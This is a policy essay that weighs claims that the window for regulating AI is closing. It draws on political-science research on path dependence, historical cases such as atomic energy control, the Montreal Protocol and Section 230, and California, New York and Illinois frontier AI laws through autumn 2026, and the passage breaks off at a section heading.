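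Pierson described four features of politics that give early choices a growing advantage. People have to act together, so they tend to back the party or campaign they expect others to back. They live under many laws and institutions, and the more they build their skills and plans around these, the more they lose if they change. Officials can use their authority to rewrite the rules in their own favor. Politics is also so hard to understand that voters and officials often can't tell which policy caused which result, and they keep the beliefs they started with.

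He added three reasons why political mistakes are hard to undo: competition and learning, which weed out bad firms, are weak in politics; politicians have short time horizons; and most political institutions have a built-in bias toward the status quo. Even Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), who found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets, conceded that "less is known" outside those markets.

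Pierson's evidence includes a count by the political scientist Theda Skocpol of very large American voluntary associations, most of which had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least fifty years. That persistence through wars and a depression is impressive, but the other 21 did not stay that large for that long.

Groups that profit from an arrangement are easier to observe than most of these obstacles. They hire lobbyists, testify against changes, and make investments that pay off only if the rules stay the same. An investigator can add up the jobs, contracts and campaign money that depend on a rule and see whether the total is growing. Starting in the 1930s, for example, the US government limited tobacco production by giving farmers quotas, which became valuable property. Congress finally abolished the system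 in 2004 and arranged for quota owners and growers to receive about $10 billion. The window was still open after more than sixty years, but by then ending the quotas meant buying out their holders.

People can agree on limits more easily before anyone knows whom the limits will hurt. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a period in which AI speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They suggest that nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who might gain that much power from AI, those people will fight the restrictions. Observers can tell that this window is closing when they can name the likely winners. They can already name the leading AI companies, but not who would control the government's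 use of AI in ten years.

### Sticky institutions still change

A critic of Pierson could reply that political arrangements that looked permanent have often changed. Pierson's account allows for this, since he describes political development as punctuated by critical junctures, moments that reshape what comes after. The 2008 banking crisis led to a sweeping new American banking law within two years.

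Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related complaint about two forecasts in which people gradually lose control of society to AI. The forecasts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the opposition it would provoke, so they don't account for ways the trend might branch or reverse. This is a fair criticism of assuming that any trend will continue in one direction, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

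Legislatures also change policy between crises, often by adding new rules to old ones. Congress required warning labels on cigarette packs in 1965 and barred cigarette advertisements from radio and television starting in 1971, decades before its 2009 law on tobacco products. An observer who looked only for a ban on cigarettes, which Congress never passed, would have concluded that nothing had changed.

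Gradual revision took more than forty years in that case, and a crisis brings change only after the harm. A closing-window claim therefore depends on whether the correction would come before the damage becomes permanent. Fixing a bad reporting rule can wait until the next revision, but that may be too late for a rule that lets a company release something nobody can recall.

### Precedents and legal defaults

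People who write laws and treaties usually copy definitions from earlier ones, and officials then treat the copied version as normal. MacAskill and Moorhouse give precedent as one reason to think that some windows close years before the problem arrives. Governments are now settling norms and laws on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Those rules could affect how large a drone army each country builds later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. They point out that the last significant one has lasted almost sixty years nearly unchanged, so the next ones might still apply when advanced AI makes asteroid mining profitable.

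The space example is weaker than it looks. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stops countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't clearly settle who owns what a company digs up there. In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own the resources they extract, and Luxembourg passed a similar law two years later. Governments worked around the treaty without changing its text. For most of the past sixty years nobody could have made money from an asteroid, so the treaty's survival is weak evidence of how well a precedent holds up once someone can.

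A legal default is the rule that applies if nobody acts. Defaults are powerful because legislatures often fail to act. Supporters of a law that expires after three years have to find the votes to renew it, whereas a law with no expiry date stays in force unless its opponents find the votes to repeal it. To judge how much a default matters, one can look for an expiry date, count the bodies that would have to approve a change, and check whether later laws and court rulings have copied the wording. There is also statistical evidence that laws persist. Still, legislatures can repeal laws and courts can overrule their own decisions, so a precedent usually makes later change harder but not impossible.

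An expiry date can address the worry that a hasty law will entrench a mistake. But a good law with an expiry date will also lapse if the public has lost interest by the time it needs renewing.

### Long lead times

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that windows close early because of time lags. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution. People need time to learn, and a minister who knows nothing about AI when progress suddenly accelerates may never catch up. Elected officials serve fixed terms, and companies can take months or years to replace a chief executive. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to later, more capable AI, but they doubt that even superintelligent AI would necessarily make these processes much faster.

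The last useful day to start is the date of the danger minus the lead time. If a treaty takes four years and governments need it by 2030, they have to begin in 2026, although nothing visible will happen that year to show that the chance has gone. Elections set clearer deadlines. In November 2024, Americans chose the president whose term runs until January 2029. If an intelligence explosion comes in 2028, as some expect, the last regular chance to elect the president who would handle it has already passed, and people can only advise or restrain the one in office.

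A reader can check such a claim by looking up how long similar projects took and asking which steps people could shorten. Past averages can mislead. Vaccines usually took many years to develop, but in 2020 companies had COVID-19 vaccines in use within a year of learning the virus's genetic sequence, because governments paid for factories before the trials had finished and companies ran steps at the same time. Money can't shorten a presidential term, and it may not do much to speed up negotiations between governments that distrust each other.

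Once the last starting date passes, it is too late to be ready for that particular danger. The work may still be worth doing, because a treaty finished two years late can help with later dangers.

### Fading public attention

Alarm about a problem rarely lasts. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs called the usual pattern the "issue-attention cycle". The public discovers a problem and demands a solution, then learns how much a solution would require, and slowly turns to something else. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream no longer favors action, even though the problem remains.

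Fading attention is probably the easiest mechanism to track. Pollsters regularly ask people to name the country's most important problem, and anyone can count the hearings, bills and news stories about AI each month. If all of these measures fall after an incident, the window is closing. It will probably open again after the next incident, but nobody can say when that will be, and the politicians in office then may be less sympathetic.

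An advocate who misses one peak of public attention can draft a better bill before the next, so attention alone is a weak reason to accept a bad law. But the agencies and programs that governments create while people are alarmed tend to outlast the alarm. Advocates therefore have a real reason to hurry even when the window will reopen, though any mistakes they make by rushing may also remain in force long after the public has stopped paying attention.

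## Comparing the claim with past decisions to wait

Someone who says that 2027 will be too late is predicting how a delay will turn out. Governments have put off many decisions, so past cases can show how often the chance to act came back and what was lost by waiting. Researchers have counted such cases for ordinary laws, but for dangerous technologies there are mostly individual histories.

### Votes that could have gone either way

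Laws that passed were usually more popular to begin with than bills that failed, so comparing the two doesn't show how much missing its moment hurts a proposal. *How long do policy changes matter*, by the economist Freitas-Groff (2023), avoids this problem by studying only close votes. It follows more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in referendums from 1900 onward, each of which finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that gets 49.5%, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed the results. If the two groups differ a lot decades later, the result of the vote is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

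A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, and then the share in force leveled off. Only votes from before the mid-1920s can have a hundred-year record, but the gap also exceeded 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years.

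A narrow defeat therefore cut a policy's chance of being law a century later by about half. Nearly two in five of the defeated policies were in force by then anyway, so losing didn't permanently close the window, but a few hundred votes still made a large difference.

The figures are also a reason not to rush, because a bad law that passes narrowly will probably outlast everyone who voted for it. Suppose a legislator can pass a flawed bill now or lose the vote and hope for a better one. If the flawed law has an 80% chance of lasting and the better one has a 40% chance of ever arriving, the better law must be worth at least twice as much to justify losing. This rough calculation leaves out the harm done in the meantime and the chance that somebody repairs the flawed law. It also treats postponing a vote as losing it, although supporters who postpone may keep more of their momentum.

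Freitas-Groff thinks the policies lasted mainly because people stopped thinking about them. The study found no sign that voters changed their minds after a policy passed, or that having a policy in place increased support for it over time. This is evidence against Pierson's account, in which people and groups adapt to a law and then defend it. Measures that affected more people, or that got more news coverage before the vote, were less likely to last. AI gets a lot of coverage, so both defeats and victories for AI bills may be less final than the averages suggest.

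Proposals that legislators can strengthen or weaken also had different outcomes. In Congress, failed policies often passed later in a weaker form, and something similar happened with taxes. For example, someone who wants the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model might lose in 2027 and get a reporting requirement in 2030.

Charities that fund campaigns have often assumed that winning brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff puts the average gain at 100 years or more. But a gap of 40 or 50 percentage points over a century adds only 40 or 50 years, so about half of that estimate has not been observed. Those 40 or 50 years are still about ten times what the charities assumed.

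*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) fits Freitas-Groff's result fairly well, since many supporters of a failed measure get another chance but most of the loss remains. The study covers 1,640 referendums on preserving open land, which 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. Towns where the first measure barely failed tended to try again soon, and second attempts succeeded about half the time. The study concludes that voters often reverse an initial defeat. On average, though, those towns went on to pass only about 0.28 more measures than towns where the first one barely passed, which made up a little over a quarter of the one-measure gap left by the first vote. Some of the later votes had little time for a second try before the data end.

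### Alarms that people called false

Waiting looks wise if most alarms turn out to be false. Critics of precaution have published long lists of supposed overreactions. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 of these cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk didn't exist.

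Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third of the cases, the danger was real. For example, one book on the critics' side had dismissed acid rain, but a federal research program found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. In another third, scientists hadn't settled the question. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, or cases in which the critics had looked at only one of several risks.

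The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox replied the same year in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcoming the idea of checking but objecting that the criteria were questionable and labeled many highly uncertain risks as "real". The definition makes false alarms hard to find, because an unsettled case can never count as one. If we leave out the unsettled cases and those that failed the definition for other reasons, there are four false alarms and roughly 29 real dangers, so about one in eight was a false alarm. Some unsettled cases may also have changed category since. The chapter listed mobile phones and brain cancer as unsettled, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization concluded that phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

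Even one in eight is low for a list that critics compiled to show overreaction. But the review tests only whether the dangers were real, not whether governments could have waited to act.

One of the four false alarms does involve a deadline. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu, and one died. The virus resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Officials also remembered the 1957 flu pandemic, which killed about 70,000 Americans. It arrived earlier than expected, and doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before the worst outbreaks. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The committee never properly discussed this, and some members apparently thought distribution would take too long.

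President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population against a pandemic that never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the program because the vaccine seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

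Hansen and Tickner don't think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists believed at the time. A stockpile would still have been a good compromise. Making the vaccine takes months and injecting it takes weeks, so storing it would have removed most of the lead time while leaving the riskier decision, whether to inject it, until more was known. The officials who rejected a stockpile were trying to avoid repeating the mistake of 1957, and they treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision.

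### Doubts about very long shadows

People who think the effects of early choices last for centuries can cite a large body of economic research, including findings that the slave trade still holds back African economies and that colonial boundaries still cause poverty in Peru. If such distant events still matter this much, almost any early decision about AI might too.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) gives a statistical reason for doubt. Neighboring places tend to be alike, so a map of incomes has broad hills rather than random spikes. A map of something unrelated from the past, such as medieval heresy trials, has hills too, and its peaks will often line up with the peaks or valleys of the income map by chance. Standard tests treat every town as a separate piece of evidence, so these chance matches can look statistically significant. When Kelly generated pairs of unrelated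 artificial maps with moderately broad hills, nearly half passed a test that should let through only one in twenty.

Only about a quarter of 27 well-known studies held up once Kelly allowed for this. Conley and Kelly (2024) revised that paper under the same title, *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, using better methods on 30 studies. They found that only two still met the usual standard of significance and two more met a looser one. They stress that this doesn't disprove the rest. The past may matter as much as claimed, but the data can't show it.

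The criticism doesn't apply to the referendum study, which compares narrow wins with narrow losses and doesn't depend on matching maps. So there is good evidence that a vote can matter for several decades, sometimes a century, and much weaker evidence for effects that last many centuries.

### The bomb, 1946 to 1968

The best-known case of a window that closed is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium and every plant that could turn it into bomb material. President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, took a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, adding punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its few bombs only after the controls were working.

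Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before inspection was worked out. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan won the commission's vote in December by ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Talks continued until 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August that year.

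American officials badly overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought they might need as long as twenty years. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

After the test, any plan for abolition needed two rival governments to give up a weapon they already had and would still know how to make. Abolition also became harder to verify each year, because production kept adding material that someone could hide. In May 1955 the Soviet government acknowledged that a state could evade inspectors and make bombs in secret.

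It is less clear whether anyone could have used the window while it was open. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and spies had already given Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American design. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have let foreign inspectors into Soviet plants on any terms. If they are right, the first premise of the argument for hurrying was false, and a faster or more generous offer from Washington would have failed too.

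The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognizes as nuclear powers the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five promise to negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty couldn't restore a world without the bomb, but it probably did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty was only part of the reason, because American promises to defend allies also discouraged some countries from building their own weapons.

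In 1958, when only three countries had nuclear weapons, Ireland proposed an agreement to stop their spread. France and China tested their first bombs during the ten years it took to get a treaty. An earlier treaty probably wouldn't have stopped either country, since neither joined the actual one until 1992.

### A tax that states collected late

In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Quill v. North Dakota* that a state couldn't make a seller collect sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. Quill sold office supplies by mail, and fewer than 2% of Americans had internet access at the time. Buyers still owed the tax, but hardly anyone paid it voluntarily.

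Somebody might have warned in 1995 that Congress had to end the exemption before online retailers grew rich enough to defend it. Events supported that warning, since online retailers gained from the exemption and lobbied to keep it, and the Court's precedent protected them by default. The Senate passed a bill to end the exemption in 2013, but the bill did not pass the House.

In June 2018, the Court overruled itself by five votes to four in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. Until then, the chance to change the rule had remained open to anyone who could persuade five justices. By January 2023, all 45 states with a statewide sales tax required large out-of-state sellers to collect it.

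By 2017 the delay was costing states and cities $8 billion to $13 billion a year in uncollected tax, by a federal estimate, and shops that had closed because online rivals could undercut them didn't reopen. Waiting did make compliance easier. In 1992 a small mail-order firm would have struggled to follow the rules of more than 6,000 taxing jurisdictions, but by 2018 software could do it.

### Strict rules that scientists relaxed

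Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, because nobody knew whether bacteria carrying it might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued strict guidelines in 1976.

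Nobody had seen any harm, so the scientists were acting on a guess, and it was too pessimistic. Tests suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to survive in people or spread disease. The NIH loosened its rules substantially in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

Because of the precaution, researchers postponed work for some months and then worked under awkward arrangements for a few years. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to produce insulin had to work at Porton Down, a British germ-warfare center, because its experiment required the highest level of containment. Genentech produced insulin first, using a synthetic gene, which the strictest rules didn't cover, and American patients could buy it by 1983.

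The NIH could change the guidelines that followed Asilomar without a vote in Congress. For closing-window claims, this matters more than whether Asilomar proves that scientists can regulate themselves, as is often claimed. Legislators introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s, and none passed. If one had become law, biologists would have needed a majority in both houses to relax it, while the public was losing interest.

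Some precautions fade more slowly. Food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, is another of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after studies found that animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Later reviews found the food safe, and in 1983 the Food and Drug Administration allowed companies to irradiate spices. By then many shoppers didn't want irradiated food, and they remained reluctant after the rule ended.

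### A weak treaty that grew stronger

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but governments didn't agree on worldwide limits until the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Halving use wouldn't have been enough, because the gases stay in the air for 50 to 100 years and would have kept building up.

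The negotiators had expected to learn more, so the treaty requires a scientific review at least every four years. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list, and the change binds all of them without further ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved that date up to 1996. Chemical companies had found substitutes by then, partly because the first weak limits had created a market for them.

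Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level around 2066. The thirteen-year delay between the warning and the treaty deepened the hole and caused additional skin cancers, which no later agreement could undo. But neither the delay nor the treaty's weak first version prevented the solution.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that international rules seldom come from foresight alone. It cites the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter capital rules for banks. It also argues that crises produce good rules mainly where institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. If so, a missed window will often open again, but only after a disaster.

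The Montreal Protocol fits this pattern only partly. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 caused wide alarm, but governments signed the treaty before scientists had firmly established that CFCs had caused the hole. The paper's examples also include only crises that led to some kind of response, so they can't show how many crises led to none.

### The argument over the internet

In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for users' messages because it moderated them, which gave companies a reason not to moderate. Section 230 removed that reason. It also protected companies that didn't exist yet, including Facebook and YouTube, from most lawsuits over users' posts.

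Critics say Congress gave away its leverage by granting online platforms legal protection under Section 230 before it knew what they would become, and that the companies then grew too powerful for anyone to take the protection back. By the end of 2025, Congress had made only one major exception, in 2018, for sex trafficking and prostitution.

The law's survival is weak evidence of lock-in, though, because many people think it is a good law and its opponents disagree about what should replace it, which can be enough to keep a law in place for decades. Many Democrats complain that platforms leave too much harmful material up, while many Republicans complain that they take too much down. Other governments have since regulated the same companies. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, Britain passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and Australia barred children under 16 from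 holding social media accounts in December 2025. Regulating platforms was therefore still possible a quarter of a century after Section 230, although waiting may have done harm.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, draws a lesson from a different part of internet history, network security. Engineers designed the early protocols for a small community of people who trusted each other. Researchers knew the dangers early. A 1976 article reported 339 computer crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. Bommasani and colleagues argue that by the time the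 internet had become a commercial network with many owners, the flaws were "locked in" and the chance to secure the foundations had gone. They conclude that the opportunity to set up good AI governance may not last indefinitely either.

Some of the evidence supports claims that an AI window of opportunity is closing. Engineers published a replacement for the internet's addressing system in 1998 because the old one was running out of addresses, and more than 25 years later it carried only about half of the traffic that reached Google. Each network gained little by switching before the others did.

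But engineers also repaired a large part of the original design without rebuilding the internet. As late as 2015, browsers loaded fewer than half of all web pages over an encrypted connection. By the early 2020s they loaded more than 80% that way, after free security certificates became available and browser makers began to warn users about unprotected sites.

Also, people in the 1970s probably could not have written the right security rules. Researchers did not publish the type of cryptography that protects today's web until 1976, and few people expected strangers to shop or bank over the network. Rules from that time might have missed the main dangers or kept the internet small.

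The report doesn't establish what the missed chance cost. It says in one sentence that the failure costs the United States millions of dollars a year, and in the next that consumers lose between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP, which would be roughly $260 billion to $1.2 trillion. Much of that loss comes from stolen passwords, fraud and faulty programs, which better protocols wouldn't have prevented. The report also acknowledges that AI differs from the early internet, since developers can test a model in isolation and better control its release. The report is right that some early choices are expensive to correct, but its claim that the chance had passed is too strong.

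### Where waiting did the most damage

| Case | What threatened to close the window | Could people still act later? | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic weapons, 1946–49 | A rival got the bomb, and nobody could take back the knowledge | Partly: the 1968 treaty slowed the spread | An arms race and a lasting risk of nuclear war |
| Flu vaccine, 1957 | Lead time | Not for the people who had already caught it | An unknown share of about 70,000 American deaths |
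| Sales tax on distant sellers, 1992–2018 | Legal precedent and lobbying | Yes, after one court ruling | Billions of dollars a year |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–82 | For research, strict early rules that might have stuck | Yes: the NIH relaxed them | Months of postponed work, then costly safeguards |
| Ozone layer, 1974–87 | Gases that stay in the air for decades | Yes, though recovery is slow | Additional skin cancers |
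| Internet security, from the 1970s | Growing returns to shared protocols | Partly: the web is now mostly encrypted | Disputed |
| Section 230, from 1996 | Lobbying and legal default | Yes abroad, disputed in the United States | Disputed |

In the cases where people recovered, some body could still correct the earlier decision by its ordinary procedures: the Supreme Court by overruling itself, the NIH by rewriting its guidelines, and the members of the ozone treaty by voting. In 1949 the correction depended on a government giving up something it had just acquired, and in 1957 it depended on time that no institution could supply. The presence of powerful opponents doesn't explain the difference, because online retailers and chemical companies had money and good lobbyists and still lost in the end.

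In the cases where waiting went well, people also learned something useful in the meantime. Software made the sales tax easier to collect, experiments showed which DNA research was safe, and companies developed substitutes for CFCs. From 1946 to 1949, American officials learned very little that made a deal with Stalin easier.

A weak first rule doesn't always lead to a stronger one. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators included a way to tighten the treaty, but the 1965 US law on cigarette warnings barred states from requiring stronger ones, such as the skull and crossbones that one South Dakota proposal would have put on every pack. Bommasani and colleagues count this restriction among the reasons the country responded so slowly to smoking. Someone deciding whether to accept a weak AI law should therefore check who could strengthen it, and by what vote.

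These seven cases can't show how often windows close. People who write about technology policy chose them because they are famous, and a case usually becomes famous because it ended in disaster or striking success. That leaves out thousands of postponed decisions that made no difference, as well as any chances that vanished before anyone noticed them, so the selection could mislead in either direction. Freitas-Groff's referendums are much closer to a fair sample, but state voters are seldom asked about anything that could spread irreversibly. The bomb is the closest comparison here for that kind of danger, but it is a single case, and its window may never have been open.

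## Judging claims about AI laws

The United States is a good test of whether a missed chance to pass an AI law comes back. People who wanted binding rules for frontier models lost in California in September 2024 and in Washington, D.C., four months later. By December 2026, three large states had laws on frontier AI, and the party more eager for a federal law was about to take control of Congress.

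### What the veto in California cost

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders without a vote in Congress, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025. But the US AI Safety Institute, a government team created under Biden's policy, continued to test frontier models under Trump after it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

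California came closer to a lasting law in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

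Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It drew on the California expert report he had requested in 2024 and kept the 10^26 threshold, so his objection about size can't have been decisive. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it the following March to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois had enacted SB 315 by July 2026. The Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*), whereas California and New York rely on companies to report on themselves.

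| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | State laws enacted in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write one before training and publish an edited copy | Publish one, in all three states |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York |
| Independent audit | Every year from January 2026 | Illinois only, and not yet in force |
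| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down | No such duty in California or New York |
| Release | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm | No such ban in California or New York |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, if the violation caused harm or imminent danger | $1 million in California and New York |

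The veto delayed disclosure by a year, from January 2025, when SB 1047 would have taken effect, to January 2026, when SB 53 did. It has delayed audits by eleven months so far. The ban on dangerous releases has not been revived. New York's legislature included one in the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the final version left it out. Fines are also smaller, since a company that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have owed $100 million under SB 1047, a hundred times California's current maximum. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form.

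Nobody has shown that the missing duties would have changed what a company did. The obvious case to consider is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found security flaws in every major operating system. SB 1047 would have required Anthropic to take reasonable care that the model didn't enable a catastrophe. Anthropic limited access to the model anyway, so the law would probably have made little difference, though it might have with a more careless company.

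Amodei's later view that a law written in 2023 or 2024 could have aimed at the wrong risks also supports the veto. This is a better argument against detailed testing rules than against SB 1047, whose central duty was to take reasonable care. Legislators can impose that duty without knowing which danger will come first, just as drivers must take care even though the law doesn't list every way to crash. But the duty is vague, so companies may not learn what counts as reasonable until a court tells them.

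### Did advocates push too early?

Two months after the veto, Leicht (2024), a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had mostly wasted the window that ChatGPT opened in late 2022. His complaint was about timing, and he accepted that the risks were real.

Advocates were trying to regulate abilities that models didn't have yet, so they needed vivid scenarios to persuade anyone. They usually hedged, but politicians remembered the scenarios without the hedges. When evidence suggested that the AI models of the time gave little help with biological weapons, advocates who had stressed that danger lost credibility. The laws they proposed were also politically awkward, because companies would have to do the paperwork immediately, while nobody would notice a disaster that didn't happen.

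Leicht thought the fight over SB 1047 had done further damage by bringing its opponents together. He expected them to be more effective next time because they would already be organized and would know which attacks worked. He would have preferred to use the first window to build and fund government institutes like the one that became CAISI, and to postpone the fight over binding rules until the risks were easier to see.

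Ten months later SB 53 was law, so the opponents weren't strong enough to stop the next bill. They may have shaped it, though, since it left out the parts of SB 1047 that frightened companies most. Opponents of regulation then organized much as Leicht had predicted, through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans these groups backed lost in the November 2026 election. But Republicans lost heavily across the country that night, and many of those candidates would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements, so their losses are weaker evidence against Leicht than they seem.

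It's harder to say whether the 2024 campaign helped or hurt the laws that followed. Wiener reused parts of SB 1047 in SB 53, including whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the expert report grew out of the same dispute. In Kingdon's terms, the failed bill left a worked-out proposal in the policy stream. Leicht could reply that new AI capabilities changed people's minds and that advocates would have won in 2025 without the earlier fight. OpenAI's record gives him some support. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in September 2026 it endorsed four more California bills, saying it had reconsidered some of them because of a recent jump in capabilities.

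Both accounts can be partly true, and no one can rerun 2024 to find out. The advice about institutions has held up best. Leicht warned that CAISI's predecessor was vulnerable because Biden had created it alongside a contentious order, yet it survived the order's revocation. By July 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was crediting Trump with strengthening it (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

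Leicht also acknowledged that his argument would fail in some cases. He wrote that advocates should have pushed harder if they believed 2023 and 2024 were their only chance. And if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first, there may be no better moment to wait for. His case for patience therefore assumes that the window reopens, as it did in California after a year.

### The autumn of 2026

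On 9 September 2026 OpenAI published a statement by Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. It called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and described "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaced the institutions that govern it. Lehane wanted Congress to act "before it adjourns", which could mean the break before the November elections or the end of the session in January. He said what would close the window, but not how anyone could tell that AI had outpaced the institutions.

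OpenAI also has an interest here, because a national standard would suit it better than many state laws. In July Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond a common core of disclosure, incident reports and audits. Eight weeks later he endorsed bills on auditors, chatbots for teenagers and the screening of synthetic DNA. Still, a company asking for binding rules on itself is better evidence of a policy window than one asking for rules on its rivals.

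On 10 September, senators from both parties expected to introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 15 September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported the same day that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

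On 16 September, Everett and Gold judged in Semafor that the pre-election window was "essentially shut". By the 28th, the only AI measure that looked plausible before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A day later, the bipartisan talks had stalled and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

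OpenAI's window was the time left before the technology got ahead of government, while Semafor's was the time left on the Senate's calendar. Only Semafor's claim was precise enough to check, and it was right.

### After the election

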